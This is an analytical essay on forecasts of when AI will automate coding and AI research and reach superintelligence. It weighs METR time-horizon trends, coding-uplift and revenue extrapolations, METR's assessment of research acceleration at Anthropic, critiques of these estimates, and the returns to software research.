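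A case for the faster curve therefore needs a reason why later doublings should be easier. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that moving from week-long to year-long tasks might be about twice as easy as moving from hour-long to week-long ones, because it takes few new skills. titotal doubted this even for people, since an amateur can complete a week's job by following tutorials, while a year's job needs experience. He doubted it more for AI, because it learns from examples, and long projects provide few of them. Another argument, which the forecasters themselves declined to rely on, was that an AI better than any human should have an infinite horizon. But METR scores absolute success, and people also fail more often as tasks get longer, so even a superhuman AI might have a finite horizon.

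In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard AI finds tasks of each length. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some doublings are therefore easier than others. Outside that range, the relation between length and difficulty was close to a straight line, so the tasks METR has measured give no sign that doublings get easier as tasks get long. The disagreement is about tasks that take weeks or years, and nobody has comparable data for those.

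titotal's other objections concerned how the model fitted together. The allowance for AI's help with research applied to every curve, so the "exponential" one also accelerated. Run backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. A graph that the group circulated as its prediction did not come from the model at all.

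Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 and agreed to fix most of the mistakes, but they did not accept that the mistakes invalidated the main conclusion. An updated model with medians of 2029 and 2030 still gave superhuman coders a 25–40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and they challenged critics to produce a better forecast. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a third party argued that titotal was sometimes too strict in demanding that every curve match past data.

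titotal was right about the model, and the forecasters were right that an early date does not depend on it. The critique ends with six curves that could each claim to fit the data, none of which titotal endorses. Steady doubling at the recent pace, with no curve that reaches infinity, meets Jurkovic's bar in mid-2027 and Lifland's in mid-2029. Steady doubling at METR's original pace gives 2031 and 2035, and a curve that levels off gives never. The two steepest reach Jurkovic's bar in mid-2026, which has come and gone without a superhuman coder.

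### When the tasks run out

The time-horizon method needs tasks that the best AI fails. Once an AI passes nearly all of them, METR cannot measure the task length at which the AI's success rate drops to half. METR (2026) enlarged its collection that January from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This kept the method usable for a few more months.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in mid-January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In early March, Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already looked far too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from a previous best of about five. But the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. Uncertainty about the starting point alone therefore makes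 the date uncertain by about a year at the recent pace of doubling and two years at the original pace.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then scored at least 16 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 38 of METR's hardest tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, though the model still misread subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

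That update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued for some abilities, but the models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A program could check all of METR's original tasks, and companies can train AI intensively on such work, so the old trend may describe the part of an engineer's job that AI learns fastest.

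Other evidence also points to lower performance on real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* pointed out that no model in METR's original data succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Kelly Hong tested six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Two of the six lead Epoch's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

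In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' scores on Epoch's index into METR-style 80% horizons and compared them with data OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data.

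A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast dates by five doublings, or about a year and a half at the recent pace, but leave the trend otherwise intact. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the converted one between June and October. If so, dates from METR's trend are too early by a growing amount. The comparison is uncertain because the long horizons are conversions that METR never measured, some tasks in the companies' records may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic, which may be ahead, has not published comparable data. I would not treat 33 as a precise correction, but a forecaster needs a reason to apply no correction at all.

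The estimated doubling time depends less on the human timings than the horizons do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked those timings in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the timings could more than double or halve every horizon, but that would shift a forecast date by only four to eight months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possible bias that remains untested.

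### Coding uplift

The AI Futures Model replaced the *AI 2027* model in December 2025. It forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive by simulating the growth of effective compute, rather than tying progress directly to the calendar. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for gains in software efficiency, and its growth depends on chips, human researchers and how much AI helps them. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level, so if spending on chips slows, the forecast date automatically moves later. But the model still used METR's horizons to set that level, so the disputes about which horizon to use and how the trend curves also applied to it.

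In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added an alternative they liked better. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers who use it. An uplift of 1x means no help, so the quantity that starts near zero and grows is uplift minus 1. Suppose it doubles every $T$ months, and write $U_0$ for today's uplift and $U_{AC}$ for the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives:

$$t_{AC} = t_0 + T\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

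Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x today, an uplift of 20x at arrival, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts arrival in May 2028.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
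| 2x | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

People who disagree only about how much AI helps engineers today can therefore reach dates more than two years apart. Shortening the doubling time from five months to three and a half moves the date from May 2028 to November 2027. The threshold for arrival matters much less. The full AI Futures Model implies a threshold of 32x, which the forecasters lowered because AI may do coding tasks less efficiently than people do. Using 32x instead of their lower figure adds less than four months. This low sensitivity to the threshold is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where changing the threshold could move the date by years.

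Its main weakness is that nobody has a good measurement of today's uplift. METR has run the most careful experiments. In early 2025 it compared how long experienced developers took to work on familiar software with and without AI. They took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but believed they were 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) recounts. A 19% slowdown is an uplift of 0.84x, which makes uplift minus 1 negative, so the formula can't produce a date.

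METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI (a 1.2x speedup), while new recruits took 4% less (1.04x). Both confidence intervals still included a slowdown.

METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. AI presumably helps those people and tasks most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

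Anthropic's surveys of its own staff give much higher figures. Employees' average estimate of their own speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to April 2026. These estimates may be too high. Respondents were judging their employer's tools, and developers in METR's first experiment overrated their own speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overrated theirs by the same factor, the true figure would be 2.8x, and the formula would give early 2028. Nobody knows whether they did. Some of the gap between METR and Anthropic must also be real, since the surveys came later and covered people using newer models.

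The forecasters also used the surveys to estimate the doubling time. Going from 1.25x to 4x multiplies uplift minus 1 by 12, which implies a doubling about every two months. They lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The forecasters argue that a constant bias in the surveys would not change the growth rate. That holds if staff exaggerate the gain by the same proportion every time, but the early figure is so close to 1x that a small error in it greatly changes the estimated growth rate. If the true uplift at the start was 1.1x, the rise to 4x took almost five doublings instead of three and a half.

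### Revenue

Lifland and colleagues also extrapolate the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. They relate revenue to Epoch's capabilities index, where each 15-point gain has come with a tenfold rise in revenue, and then guess how much a company would be earning when it has just built an Automated Coder. Companies know their revenue far more exactly than they know how much AI raises their engineers' productivity, and revenue reflects what customers are willing to pay for AI.

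Forecasting from revenue again requires deciding what counts as arrival, and no fact about coding ties the Automated Coder to a particular revenue. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect growth to slow and use 5–7x a year as their median estimate of the current rate. At 6x a year, a tenfold error in the guessed revenue at arrival moves the date by about 15 months. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how a company divides its chips between serving customers and doing research, so it could stall while AI kept improving, or grow because more offices bought the same product.

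Tenfold annual revenue growth would have to slow within the years the forecast covers, unless AI had transformed the economy by then. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion a year in revenue by July 2026, so the larger of the two had at least $50 billion. Three more years of growth at that rate would take that company to at least $50 trillion a year, a large fraction of the world's output.

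### Three methods, one set of forecasters

When Kokotajlo put his own estimates into all three methods, they gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. This made him slightly more confident, since he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied. As a fourth check, he compared the pace of events with the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

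The three methods have different weaknesses, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. All three use the same simulation of effective compute, so an error there moves every date in the same direction. Each also requires a guess about conditions when the Automated Coder exists, and someone who already expects it in about 2028 will tend to guess the revenue and uplift they expect for that year. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, and the one exception they state is that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before settling his.

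The three forecasters' final dates from August agree much less than Kokotajlo's three methods do.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same data and the same model, but their medians are more than two years apart. Part of the difference comes from adjustments outside the model, such as Lifland's allowance for shortages of training data. Even so, who made the forecast is a better predictor of its date than which quantity it used. The agreement within Kokotajlo's forecast is evidence that his beliefs are consistent, but only weak evidence that they are right.

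It also did little to keep the group's dates stable when new evidence came out. The group changed them in November because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measured something different, the overall pace of research.

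## Dates from AI speeding up AI research

Most forecasts that put superintelligence before 2029 depend on a feedback loop in which AI helps people build better AI, which then helps them more. Benchmark trends are poor evidence about whether that loop has started. Scores could double every four months even if humans did all the research, and anyone who extends the trend still has to guess what score an AI would need to replace researchers. Measuring the pace of research avoids some of this guesswork. It also reflects obstacles that benchmarks leave out, such as vague goals and experiments that run for weeks, because those slow a company's progress.

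The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. The AI Futures Project said this was largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. A big speed-up before coding is fully automated would therefore undercut one of the main reasons for the later dates.

Until November 2026, most evidence of a speed-up came from the companies themselves. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4x in surveys, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code a day as before. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, but METR's Thomas Kwa still thought it informative. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have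 more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

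METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is highly uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, so the choice of method adds considerable uncertainty that the confidence interval doesn't include.

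Unreleased models strengthen the case for a faster rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who saw only the public models could believe there was a single jump when the Mythos models appeared and no other change in the rate. The unreleased models don't fit that explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. A version that waited ten weeks after the jump gave 1.69x. On these fits, the jump accounts for well under half of the 1.9x speed-up.

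A bigger challenge is that the estimate fell to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's tests are also running out of hard questions, which makes recent scores less reliable.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though some researchers described "signs of life". The interviews were mixed on the cause. Of the eleven researchers METR quoted, by dprkay's count, two brought up hiring,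 and one of those two thought it mattered most. One researcher's favoured explanation was a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can therefore debate the AECI trend but cannot check the 80% figure. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it was probably not decisive.

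METR also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It said Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR admits that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*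 (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic used the same data, so their agreement adds only a little confidence.

### Why 1.7x acceleration is much bigger than 1.7x uplift

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for a 1.7x acceleration of Anthropic's overall progress. METR's numbers produce about that figure if AI gets 80% of the extra speed:

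$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72$$

Treating the causes as factors to be multiplied gives nearly the same answer, since $2^{0.8}$ is 1.74.

This means AI has to make each researcher far more than 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI progress comes both from researchers finding better algorithms and from using more computation to train each model. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra speed. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would need to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double.

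Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas for better algorithms. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, and the computing power stays on trend, making algorithmic progress n times faster takes n² times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses 2x to 3x for algorithms, which means an uplift of 4x to 9x for researchers.

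Both steps fit in one formula. Let $\sigma$ be the share of normal progress that comes from better algorithms, $U$ the uplift to researchers and $\alpha$ the weight of labour in finding algorithms. The acceleration $A$ of overall progress is then

$$A = 1 + \sigma\,(U^{\alpha} - 1)$$

Cotra's equal weighting makes $\alpha$ 0.5, and the estimate of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to $\sigma$ between one half and two thirds. With those values, a 1.7x uplift accelerates progress by only 1.15x to 1.2x. A 1.7x acceleration requires an uplift of about 4x to 6x.

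Even that is probably too low, because the formula doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. A company that speeds up uses up its easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about the old rate. AI then has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift needed today, after several months of faster progress, is about 10x. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of 12x in an informal poll.

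Cotra compares a 10x uplift to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days go by for each day outside. Hiring ten times the staff would achieve less, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the kind of speedup in Cotra's comparison "serial labour acceleration". At 4x, Anthropic's AI would be worth as much to it as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached 4x, but said he would move to much earlier dates if it had. If METR is right and computing power for experiments stayed on trend, Anthropic has probably now passed 4x.

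### Six ways to get a date

Lifland and colleagues used METR's result and other data from Anthropic to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. They published five days after METR and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though probably none big enough to change the conclusion.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste, continuing at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
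| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR | Median of February 2027 |

The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It extends AI's current research taste in a straight line at the recent pace, with no further speed-up from automation. This gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. This is the most persuasive of the six because it does not need METR's guess about the 80%. It works whatever caused the faster pace, as long as that cause persists.

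The September 2027 forecast is also less sensitive to the size of the acceleration than one might expect. That date was about ten months away when the group published. If progress is running at 1.4 times its old rate instead of 1.9 times, the same progress would take just under fourteen months, and the SAR would arrive around the end of 2027. The true delay would be longer, because a slower pace over the past year would also mean that AI's research taste is worse today than the group assumed.

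The latest date, mid-2028, comes from extrapolating the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff, even though critics think those reports are exaggerated. The method assumes steady exponential growth, which the group suspects is too slow. There are also good reasons to distrust the reports. In a May survey on AI use by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. That month METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

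Anthropic has also published a graph of how much of its research and development AI does at different levels of automation. Extending the graph gives a SAR in late 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Todd did much the same and found that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of the year. This method could give too early a date, because the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate. An AI that did 95% of the work could still be useless without the people who do the rest, and the company would not have a SAR.

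The next method relates AI's help with research to scores on the capabilities index. Recent points on the index must have added more uplift than earlier ones, so the group extrapolated that increase linearly. If the staff reports are accurate, the SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, uplift has risen more steeply since then, and the SAR arrives earlier, in July.

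Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, has a model in which superintelligence arrives in about a year. The group infers that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive in 2027. But the model assumes a software-only singularity, which Erdil thinks is unlikely in the next three years, so the calculation is almost irrelevant to him.

The group's last method used its full simulation, which produces many possible futures from different inputs. The group kept only the futures in which AI was accelerating progress by 1.7x in November 2026. Half of these had a SAR by February 2027. That is earlier than the straight-line estimate because, in the typical remaining future, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026, and automation then sped up progress further. When the group also required the acceleration to have been 1.2x in May, the dates moved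 later.

February 2027 deserves the least weight of any date in the table. Very few of the simulated futures had so much acceleration by November, so the filter leaves only a small set with unusual inputs. Relying on that set is fine if the model is sound and the real world happens to be unusual, but if the model left out something important, the remaining futures match METR's figure for the wrong reasons and their later dates are weak evidence. The group investigated why its model had been so far off but reached no firm conclusion.

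Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but the methods share much of their evidence, which comes mostly from one company. OpenAI, which has its own internal data, has a slightly later target. Its September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has already built an automated "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks lasting a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. This may be an easier target than a SAR, which has to be preferable to a team of the world's best researchers.

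### Superintelligence within a year, if acceleration compounds

Cotra went further than the SAR and wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This depends on acceleration compounding. Better AI would have to speed up researchers more, so that they produce the next improvement sooner, and that improvement would have to speed them up again. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

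How long AI research takes to reach a given point depends heavily on whether its pace keeps rising. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic now makes in six months the progress that would have taken a year without AI's help. If each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before, five years' worth takes under twelve months in total, and so does any larger amount. If each takes 80% as long as the one before, five years' worth takes about twenty months. If the pace stays at 2x, five years' worth takes thirty months.

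titotal criticised this same property in the *AI 2027* model. The evidence for compounding is much better now, because there is a measured acceleration and a plausible mechanism. But METR's estimate comes from comparing the average rates before and after October 2025, which gives little evidence about whether the pace was still rising within the past year. dprkay suspects that it was, with progress at about 1.5x for much of 2026 and 2x only recently.

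The speedup from AI could fail to compound if AI's ability to find new ideas improved more slowly than those ideas became harder to find, or if researchers ran short of computing power for experiments. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting this finding.

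### More chips for experiments

The most detailed objections to METR's account of the acceleration come from Tadepalli. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, which companies use to produce finished models. Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in experimental computation, which researchers use to test ideas. His calculation uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress depends on research labour $L$ and experimental computing power $C$:

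$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

Doubling $C$ relative to its trend makes software progress $2^{0.45} \approx 1.37$ times as fast. Overall progress is then 1.24 times as fast, without help from AI.

Tadepalli also thinks such an increase is very likely, because each additional chip becomes more useful when researchers suddenly produce more ideas, and a sensible company then gives them more chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. If AI makes researchers $K$ times as productive and the company scales up experimental computing power by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up and chips for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI itself and 36% for the extra chips.

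The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic could get more chips at a constant cost. Chips for experiments have to come from new purchases, from training or from serving customers, and a company whose revenue grows tenfold a year has other uses for them. For AI to account for the full 80% in this model, Anthropic must have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment, measured in doublings. Tadepalli accepts that constant costs are unrealistic, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his essay. Tadepalli calculates that the cost of an extra chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for METR's figure to hold. That is a steep rise, but outsiders can't rule it out because Anthropic has not published how it divides its chips.

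The dispute is partly about how to assign credit. If the extra experiments were only worth running because AI could write and supervise them, it is reasonable to credit them to AI, and METR may have done so. But separating AI's contribution from that of extra chips matters for forecasts, because software improvements can lead to further software improvements, while AI can't yet do much to speed up chip production. If nearly half of the speed-up needed additional chips, a company can keep it growing only by getting more chips, which makes compounding less likely.

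The table shows how much acceleration to attribute to AI under different assumptions, using the same arithmetic as the group's 1.7x.

| Total acceleration | AI's share is 80% | AI's share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.13x |
| 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.18x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 1.40x |
| 3x | 2.60x | 1.88x |

Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz. Someone who trusts the 1.4x estimate and accepts Tadepalli's split would say that events have gone as Greenblatt expected. The surprise that changed so many forecasts comes from combining 1.9x with 80%.

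### Whether researchers can really be seven times as fast

The 12x figure came from Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff chose an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli's earlier explainer used a lower figure, 7x, which was enough to produce an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.6x. He now thinks 7x has absurd consequences, because it implies that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental computing power, than give up its best AI.

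Greenblatt's model explains these numbers. Tadepalli's figure for staff follows if a team's effective speed grows with the square root of its size. A company would then need 49 times as many people to match a 7x speed-up, so with that speed-up it could fire 98% of its staff and maintain its original pace. For computing power, 7x labour is equivalent to $7^{0.55/0.45}$, or about 11 times as many chips, so the company could instead lose 91% of its chips, leaving one eleventh, and maintain the same pace.

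OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question and reported the results in a follow-up to its September post. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Applying the same formulas to those answers gives an uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 1.10x to 1.12x.

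This is a better question than asking people how many times faster they feel, since it makes them think about what they would trade. But the comparison is with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the uplift compared with no AI must be higher than 1.3x. METR's baseline period also included some AI help, which narrows the mismatch. OpenAI's researchers may also get less from their models than Anthropic's do. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly above 1.3x.

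Tadepalli's explanation is also incomplete. In Greenblatt's model, a 1.3x uplift and a doubling of experimental computing power would together accelerate overall progress by about 1.4x. That matches METR's result for all developers but is far below 1.9x. For Tadepalli's explanation to hold, the AECI estimate must be too high, the increase in chips must be much larger than a doubling, or there must be some other cause.

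### A late copy of OpenAI's speed-up

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, suggested in November 2026 that reasoning models were another cause. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI has also attributed that acceleration to them. Nobody credited it to AI agents doing research, because agents were not good enough at the time.

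Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025 and then stayed about constant, as OpenAI's had. No company's rate has yet doubled twice. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling should not be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

This would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes other developers. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and OpenAI had already sped up midway through, so adding its models raises the baseline rate. The main evidence against the idea is METR's judgement, after seeing internal data on reinforcement learning, that AI is the main reason progress is still fast. METR also thinks other factors helped start the acceleration in 2025, so both explanations could be partly right.

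If nostalgebraist is correct, the current pace may well continue for a while, as OpenAI's did. The research-taste calculation would still give a date of late 2027 or soon after, since it assumes only that the pace continues. The filtered simulation and the case for compounding would lose their basis, because both assume that AI is causing the current pace.

Google DeepMind's recovery, which Tadepalli cites, is also evidence for later dates. Six months earlier, its best public model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was much weaker than Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 Pro. If an early lead in automated research were already compounding, that gap should have widened, but Google's new models have closed most of it.

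### A controlled comparison

At the end of November, METR tried a more direct way to measure uplift. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave all participants the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, and eight hours of their own time to do it. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

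Because everyone did the same task and nobody chose their own model, this design avoids the problems that spoiled METR's earlier experiments with developers. It also relies on results rather than how fast people felt. Like OpenAI's survey, it measures the gain from one model to another. For example, if Opus 4.6 had already made people twice as fast at this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as with no AI, which is close to the minimum of 4x needed for a 1.7x acceleration.

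However, the task suits AI unusually well because running time is easy to measure, so an AI can try one change after another and keep whatever works. Performance on other research work is uneven. In OpenAI's November results, its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models), according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A researcher who becomes 1.8 times as fast at work that took half their time, and no faster at the rest, is only 1.3 times as fast overall.

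## The gap between automated research and superintelligence

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would be superhuman at one job, AI research. To predict the date of superintelligence from the date of SAR, a forecaster has to estimate the length of takeoff, the period between automated AI research and superintelligence. Tadepalli points out that people who expect later dates mostly dispute this step.

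I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a short takeoff in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that it might not. A complete version of the argument needs four premises:

1. AI that does AI research makes software progress much faster.
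2. Each improvement strengthens the AI workforce by more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next improvement.
3. Progress in AI research carries over to other fields.
4. No physical input, such as chips, power or training time, stops the process before superintelligence.

"Software" here means algorithms, training methods and data, which is everything except the chips. The argument is mainly about software because a company can use a better AI for research almost immediately, while better chips require new factories.

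The first premise has the best evidence, since research already seems to be accelerating. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also estimate how large an automated workforce would be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands.

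The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Twenty million researchers would also get in each other's way. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. But the workforce could be thousands of times less productive than its size suggests and still double a company's research effort.

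### Returns to software research

A big workforce speeds up progress once. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the returns to software research, usually written $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last one. If twice as many researchers do twice as much work, the time each doubling takes changes by a factor of

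$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

The table starts with a doubling that takes six months.

| Returns ($r$) | Work for the next doubling | Time for the next doubling | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 0.71 times as long | 17 months |
| 1.4 | 1.6 times | 0.82 times | 21 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | 5 years |
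| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 15½ years |

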